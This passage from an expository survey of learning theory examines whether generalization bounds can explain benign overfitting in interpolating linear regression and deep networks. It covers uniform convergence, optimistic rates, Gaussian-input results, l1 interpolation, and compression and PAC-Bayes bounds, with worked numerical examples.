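The last bracket is close to $\sigma^2$, because the surrogate ignores the label noise and the interpolant fits it exactly. Two-sided uniform convergence over all possible surrogates shows that the middle bracket goes to zero. The first bracket is the harm that fitting the noise does on fresh inputs. For this Negrea and colleagues use the bound from the 2020 theorem. The total approaches $\sigma^2$ under the same conditions on the covariance spectrum as in 2020. (The first version of their paper claimed slightly weaker conditions, but the proof contained an error.)

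This defence is only partial. Benign overfitting is surprising because the noise does so little harm, and the proof of that doesn't use uniform convergence. Nobody could compute the surrogate in practice, because that would require knowing the noise.

For problems without label noise, Negrea and colleagues suggest using a surrogate that keeps only part of the information in the training data. In their example, inputs are strings of bits, and the classifier misclassifies an input only if it is a training input with every bit flipped. Two-sided uniform convergence fails here, as it does in Nagarajan and Kolter's example. To build the surrogate, they redraw the first few bits of each training input at random. With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, redrawing 20 bits lowers their bound on the expected generalization gap to about 1.4 percent.

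### Counting only the predictors that interpolate

Zhou and colleagues apply uniform convergence to the interpolant itself, but only compare predictors with zero training error on the actual sample:

$$\sup_{\|h\|\le B,\;\hat L(h)=0} L(h).$$

The class excludes the problematic predictor above, because it does not fit the original labels. One-sided and two-sided bounds are also equivalent when training error is zero. The class now depends on the sample, but learning theorists have long used such classes for noiseless problems.

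They calculated this worst-case risk exactly in the limit of infinitely many junk features. It tends to $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ among interpolants with norm at most $\alpha$ times the minimum. In the limit, an interpolant whose norm is 10 percent above the minimum therefore has risk of at most $1.21\sigma^2$, and the least-norm interpolant is optimal. Low norm alone would not be enough, because the two-sided gap over all predictors with norm up to that of the interpolant grows without limit.

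Bounds that adapt to the training error already existed, under the name of optimistic rates. If $\mathcal R$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class, they have the form

$$L(h)-\hat L(h)\lesssim\sqrt{\hat L(h)\,\mathcal R^2}+\mathcal R^2 ,$$

where the symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithms. For an interpolant only $\mathcal R^2$ remains. The hidden factor is harmless in noiseless problems, where $\mathcal R^2$ goes to zero. With label noise, $\mathcal R^2$ approaches $\sigma^2$, so the factor must be exactly 1. Zhou and colleagues put the best proven factor at $200{,}000\log^3 n$.

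Koehler and colleagues reduced it to 1 for Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every interpolant of norm at most $B$ satisfies

$$L(h)\le(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n},$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of all the variances in the covariance spectrum and $\gamma$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. The bound requires $B$ to be at least the norm of the true weights $\theta^*$.

In the worked spectrum with $n=100$, the squared norm of the interpolant is about 12,300 and the variances sum to 0.0124. The formula gives about 1.54, more than 120 times the noise variance. Almost all of the sum comes from the one large variance, which has little to do with how the interpolant fits noise. A sharper version of the theorem leaves out $k$ large directions and adds a correction of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. Without the large variance, the sum is 0.0001 and the formula gives $12{,}300\times0.0001/100\approx0.0123$,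 which is the noise variance.

This agreement is not a coincidence. Koehler and colleagues also show that the interpolant's norm is at most about $\|\theta^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/T}$, where the second term is the cost of fitting the noise. Substituting this for $B$ gives

$$\frac{B^2T}{n}=\Big(\sigma+\|\theta^*\|\sqrt{T/n}\Big)^2 .$$

The growth of the norm cancels the division by $n$, leaving $\sigma^2$ and a term that goes to zero if $T/n$ does. In the example, the right-hand side exceeds the noise variance by 1.8 percent. The limit holds if $k/n$ and $n/R_k$ also go to zero. These are essentially the conditions of the 2020 theorem.

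The leading term is accurate at $n=100$, but the guarantee does not cover so small a sample. Koehler and colleagues prove only that a constant in the correction $\gamma$ is at most 66. If the constant is 66, then at 95 percent confidence $\gamma$ falls below 1 only after about 32,000 examples.

### Why this does not contradict Bartlett and Long

The Gaussian result applies to the distributions $P_n$ on which Bartlett and Long proved that model-dependent bounds are loose. Both results are correct because they concern different bounds. As Koehler and colleagues reply, their bound relies on knowing that the training error is zero, which the bounds in Bartlett and Long's theorem cannot use.

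We can check how much the training error reveals. For $n=1{,}000$, a sample from $Q_n$, where inputs repeat, has about 1,386 examples but only 1,000 distinct inputs. The interpolant outputs the average label at each, so at an input that occurs $k$ times the squared errors add up to $(k-1)\sigma^2$ on average. Summing over all inputs gives the number of examples minus the number of distinct inputs, so the training error is about

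$$\frac{1{,}386-1{,}000}{1{,}386}\,\sigma^2\approx0.28\,\sigma^2 .$$

The training error is zero on $P_n$ but not in the other case, so computing it distinguishes the two cases even though the weights have the same distribution in both.

The difference would still be visible if repetitions were rarer. With ten times as many possible inputs as examples, the training error on the modified $Q_n$ would fall to about 5 percent of $\sigma^2$, but the excess risk would also fall, to about 9 percent.

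Koehler and colleagues give the noise level as a second difference. They bound the generalization gap, which for an interpolant equals the risk, while Bartlett and Long consider excess risk. A risk bound of 0.0126 limits the size of the errors, but it shows that the predictor is nearly optimal only if we also know the noise variance is 0.0123.

Bartlett and Long named the covariance as an example of the additional information that a bound needs. The Gaussian bound uses the covariance through $T$, but $T$ does not distinguish the two cases, since inputs from $P_n$ and $Q_n$ have about the same average squared length. For interpolants from either distribution, $B^2T/n$ is about $0.83\sigma^2$, while the risk on $Q_n$ is about $1.42\sigma^2$. The theorem avoids a false guarantee because it covers only Gaussian inputs and zero training error, and $Q_n$ satisfies neither condition. The training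 error, like the covariance, is therefore useful additional information.

It remains unclear whether zero training error would be enough without the Gaussian assumption. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) extends the tight constant to predictors with nonzero training error, including ridge regression and the LASSO (which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values), but again only for Gaussian data. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) obtains the same kind of bound for other inputs, using a calculation it describes as non-rigorous. Koehler and colleagues expected their Euclidean result to hold much more broadly.

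### Where Gaussian inputs matter

For other norms, whether overfitting is benign can depend on the Gaussian assumption. Koehler and colleagues also studied the interpolant with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute weights. They showed that its risk approaches the noise level when the inputs are Gaussian, a few features are informative, and the number of junk features grows faster than exponentially in $n$.

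In September 2026, Barzilai and Shamir replaced the Gaussian inputs with random signs, scaled so that one coordinate is $\pm1$ and all others are $\pm s$ for some $s<1$. The true weights are zero, and the number of coordinates exceeds $2n2^n$. For a suitable choice of well-behaved noise, the excess risk is at least $\sigma^2\ln(n)/9$ with probability at least one fifth. This lower bound grows slowly, reaching about $0.77\sigma^2$ at $n=1{,}000$, but has no upper limit.

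With so many coordinates, every possible pattern of $n$ signs very probably occurs among the junk features. A unit of weight on any of them changes each prediction by $s$, so fitting a list of residuals requires a total weight of at least the largest residual divided by $s$, and a combination of several patterns achieves this minimum. The interpolant's weight on the first coordinate is therefore the one that makes the largest residual as small as possible. This amounts to estimating an average by the midpoint between the highest and lowest observations, which a single outlier can shift. With Gaussian junk features, the total weight required depends instead on the sum of squared residuals, as in ordinary least squares, so outliers have much less influence.

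Barzilai and Shamir found no such problem for $\ell_p$ norms with $p>1$, where the norm is the $p$-th root of the sum of $|\theta_j|^p$. Overfitting can be benign for any inputs with independent coordinates and light tails, including random signs. More junk features are required as $p$ approaches 1. Up to logarithmic factors, their number must grow faster than $n$ for $p\ge2$, faster than $n^{1.5}$ for $p=1.5$, and faster than $n^{5.5}$ for $p=1.1$.

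The $\ell_1$ example also shows that knowing the covariance and the training error exactly would not be enough to tell whether the $\ell_1$ interpolant predicts well. The earlier Gaussian results imply benign overfitting for inputs with the same covariance as the random signs, and training error is zero in both cases.

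## What follows for deep networks

Bartlett and Long studied linear regression because it is a simpler setting in which benign overfitting also occurs. Their theorem does not apply to deep networks, but it matters for explanations of deep learning because many of those are bounds computed mainly from the trained weights. Bartlett and Long also reviewed four earlier results on interpolation, most of them for neural networks. Two assume noiseless labels, and the other two no longer guarantee a small excess risk when labels are noisy.

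Some readers have drawn a much stronger conclusion, that learning theory cannot explain deep learning at all. The LessWrong post *the paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) draws it from Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment, although by "deep learning theory" its author means only the attempt to derive generalization bounds for networks. In *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) write that Nagarajan and Kolter proved that every uniform bound over a fixed set of predictors is vacuous in deep learning. Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 theorem covers only a few constructed problems, but their paper also reports experiments on trained networks, which are better evidence about practice.

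### Norm-based bounds on trained networks

Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and varied the number of training images, $n$. They updated the weights after every image and stopped training once the output for the correct digit exceeded every other output by at least 10 on 99 percent of the training images. The test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, while two norm-based bounds, including one Bartlett co-wrote in 2017, grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data therefore reduced the test error by a factor of about 2.7 and increased the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8.

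The growth came from the weights. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound that Bartlett did not co-write is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{k}\|W_k\|\;\Big(\sum_k\frac{\|W_k-Z_k\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|^2}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the margin of 10, and $Z_k$ and $W_k$ are the weights of layer $k$ before and after training. The spectral norm $\|W_k\|$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$, and the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. If the five layers share the growth equally, each spectral norm grows as $n^{0.2}$, and the exponents sum to $1+0.4-0.2-0.5=0.7$, close to the measured value.

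Measuring the distance from a better reference point would not have helped, because networks that started from the same weights but learned from different samples also ended up further apart as $n$ grew. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so they do not always grow with $n$. Older bounds based on the number of parameters shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, but for this architecture and 60,000 images they are about 21 before constants, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

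Bartlett and Long's theorem does not explain this failure, because MNIST has little label noise and these bounds also use the margins on the training data. The growth of the bounds also does not violate the antimonotonicity condition, which compares sample sizes for a fixed network.

Nagarajan and Kolter also found a network for which two-sided uniform convergence fails. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to classify which of two spheres each point was on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.1. The network learned this well, with test error falling roughly as $n^{-0.5}$. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point straight onto the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the new points, even when there were about 60,000. The altered dataset is as probable as the original, so the argument from their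 linear example applies.

Plots of the decision boundary show it bending so far around each training point that the nearest part of the other sphere falls on the same side as that point. Near new points, it usually runs between the two spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that deep networks in general learn a function that is simple on a large scale but has many small fluctuations. Bartlett and colleagues made a similar conjecture in their 2021 survey, that a simple component makes the predictions and a spiky one fits the noise. In least-norm regression, we can calculate both components because the simple one lies in the few directions of large variance and the spiky one in the long tail of low-variance directions. For realistic deep networks, the split was still a conjecture when they wrote the survey.

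### Bounds that also use the training data

Bartlett and Long's theorem does not cover bounds that use the training data, but Gastpar and colleagues proved a different limit for those bounds. It depends on the VC dimension $d$ of a class of predictors, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With $n\le d/2$ training examples, no estimate computed from the training set and the learned predictor can be within about $1/8$ of the risk for every algorithm and every distribution.

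To see why, suppose there are $d=1{,}000$ equally likely inputs with arbitrary labels, and an algorithm returns a predictor $h$ that fits a sample of 500. If the algorithm always returns $h$ when $h$ fits the sample, and $h$ is the true rule, the risk is zero. If the algorithm instead picked $h$ at random from all the predictors that fit, $h$ gets about half of the 500 or more unseen inputs wrong, so the risk is at least about 0.25. Someone who has only the sample and $h$ cannot distinguish these cases, so any estimate of the risk is off by at least about 0.125 in one of them.

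Knowing the algorithm would resolve this example, so Gastpar and colleagues also considered estimates that use a complete description of it. They found a trade-off between how well an algorithm predicts and how well its risk can be estimated. When the data do not determine the rule, an algorithm can predict well only by favouring some rules over others. If a favoured rule fits the data, the algorithm returns it, which works whenever the true rule is among the favourites. But other rules could have produced the same data, and one cannot tell from the data and the algorithm's code whether one of them did. In one problem with 11 possible labels, the risk is always either 0 or about 0.91. For a natural family of algorithms, they proved that no estimate comes within 0.45 of the risk more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for choosing between the two values by coin toss.

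Both results require a bound to be accurate even for labels that have nothing to do with the inputs. In real data the labels depend on the inputs, and a bound could be tight for images of animals with their real labels without being tight for arbitrary labellings of them. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that researchers state which distributions or algorithms a bound is meant for, though they acknowledge that others may not consider tightness in every case important. They also mistakenly describe Bartlett and Long's theorem as limited to uniform convergence, when it covers bounds proved by any method.

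### Counting the bits in a network

One long-established type of bound makes the preference for some rules explicit. Before seeing the data, we give each predictor $h$ in a countable class a weight $P(h)$, with weights that add up to at most 1. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class then satisfies

$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}} .$$

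The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on averages of independent variables) to a single fixed $h$. The probability that the risk exceeds the training error by $t$ is then at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta P(h)$ and solving for $t$ gives the square root, and the failure probabilities for all predictors add up to at most $\delta$.

A compression scheme can supply the prior weights $P(h)$. If it stores $h$ in $C$ bits, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $C\ln2+2\ln C$, so a network that compresses to a small file has a good bound however many parameters it has. PAC-Bayes bounds replace $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the divergence between $P$ and a distribution over predictors, which saves bits because the network's parameters don't have to be specified exactly.

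*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that these bounds already account for benign overfitting and other supposed puzzles of deep learning. On this view, a model that can fit anything can still generalize if it has a bias toward simple solutions, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. For example, a polynomial of degree 150 with heavier penalties on higher powers fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly.

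An illustration shows how far the countable bound can account for fitting noise. Suppose there are two classes and that 10 percent of all labels are flipped at random. A network memorizes every training label but predicts the correct class on new inputs, so its risk is 0.10, the lowest possible. Anyone who knew the correct classes could use the network to find out which training labels were flipped. Any compressed version of the network must therefore contain this information, which takes on average at least

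$$-0.1\log_2 0.1-0.9\log_2 0.9\approx0.47$$

bits per example. The complexity term is then at least about $\sqrt{0.47\ln 2/2}\approx0.40$ for any sample size. The table compares this network with one that makes the same predictions on new inputs but leaves the flipped labels unfitted, and so has a training error of 0.10. It assumes that the rule for telling the classes apart takes 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes.

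| Training examples | Bound with memorized flips | Bound without memorized flips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.41 | 0.15 |

With enough data, the bound proves that the memorizing network does better than guessing, but never that the network is nearly optimal. The bound can be sharpened for predictors with zero training error. A fixed predictor with risk $L$ fits all $n$ labels with probability $(1-L)^n$, and using this instead of Hoeffding's inequality lowers the bound's limit from 0.40 to about 0.28. Switching to PAC-Bayes does not remove the gap between the bound and the optimal risk if the random predictors also memorize the flipped labels.

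Part of the remaining looseness is unavoidable for a bound this general. Wilson states the theorem for examples that are independent but need not be identically distributed, so it also applies when the test reuses the training inputs with fresh labels. In that case, the memorized and fresh labels disagree whenever exactly one is flipped, which happens 18 percent of the time. The bound cannot fall below 0.18, even though the risk on new inputs is 0.10. Bartlett and colleagues identified the same obstacle for norm-based bounds.

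Wilson is therefore right that the capacity to fit noise need not prevent a good guarantee. In the second column, the bound approaches the true risk as data accumulate, which Bartlett and Long's theorem allows. The difficulty arises when a network actually memorizes noise and still predicts almost as well as possible.

### Altered networks and fragile measures

Few networks compress to 10 kilobytes without special treatment. A million 16-bit weights take 16 million bits, which would make the complexity term about 2.4 with a million examples. Researchers therefore restrict how the weights can vary during training, round them to a few values, and bound the error of the resulting network. Wilson reports that such methods give non-vacuous bounds even for language models with billions of parameters.

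These bounds apply to the altered network, which may behave differently from the original. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, present a bound that applies to the original network. They divide the input space into regions, and their bound is the training error plus a term that depends on how the training examples are spread over those regions. They obtain a bound of 0.3 for a large image classifier with a validation error of 0.2.

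This guarantee cannot hold as generally as they state it, because the added amount does not depend on the network. It would be the same for a lookup table that returns the memorized label for each training image and a wrong label for everything else. The table has a training error of zero and a risk of nearly 1, so the bound would be far too low. The proof appears to treat the trained network as if it were fixed before the sample was drawn. Until a corrected proof excludes such cases, the figure of 0.3 is not a reliable guarantee.

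Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, object to compression bounds for another reason. In their experiments, the compressed network's training error was large and rose with $n$ towards its test error, while the number of bits hardly changed. Much of the bound's accuracy came from directly measuring the errors of a degraded network, which explains little about the original. They also count the nearly constant number of bits as a defect, but this is less convincing, since a network that has learned a fixed rule should not need more bits as data accumulate.

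Their main claim is that many measures computed from trained weights are fragile. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on small pictures of clothing and calculated its path norm, which combines the products of weights along all routes through the network. With one common optimizer, the path norm was around $10^5$ for small samples. Switching to Adam, another optimizer, reduced it to around $0.1$, and lowering Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten brought it back above $10^5$. The test error barely changed. In networks with normalization layers, one can even increase the weights enormously without changing any prediction, so the size of the weights alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

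A PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels did better. It ranked three image datasets in the correct order of difficulty and rose steadily as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels. Because the bound uses the data and the architecture but not the trained weights, it is stable when the optimizer changes, but it cannot explain why one training method works better than another. Zhang and Louis calculate it with an approximation that leaves out feature learning, which can matter a great deal on some datasets.

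### Proposals from 2026

Another approach applies uniform convergence only to the path of weights that training visits on the actual data. The bounds that Leroux and colleagues survey contain one term for the geometry of this path and another for how strongly the path depends on the sample. Nobody can calculate the second term for practical optimizers. If a network memorizes flipped labels, this term would also have to grow in proportion to the sample size $n$, because the final weights alone contain roughly 0.47 bits of information per example about the flips.

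Newer versions replace this term with an assumption of stability, meaning that changing one training example changes the loss on any example only slightly. Memorizing noise conflicts with this assumption, because removing an example with a flipped label and retraining typically raises the loss on that example from 0 to 1. Bartlett and colleagues had already remarked that stability arguments do not appear to work for interpolation.

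Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) write in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that it remains unclear whether guarantees against overfitting apply to practical networks. They consider such guarantees only half of an explanation, because a class of predictors small enough to prevent overfitting may not contain a good one. Someone has to choose the class, or the weights $P(h)$, and experience cannot justify the choice without an assumption about how new problems resemble old ones.

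They propose favouring short programs, with length measured relative to the information already available. They prove that another predictor can outperform the resulting ideal method only to the extent that the predictor already contains information about the data. No computer can run the ideal method exactly, and they say there is only preliminary evidence that current AI systems approximate it.

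Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more optimistic. They argue that a theory describing important properties and statistics of training is emerging. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* says its author became slightly more positive after reading some of the work they cite, at least about research on the mean-field limit. This limit describes very wide networks that do not behave like linear models during training, unlike those in the better-understood linear regime.
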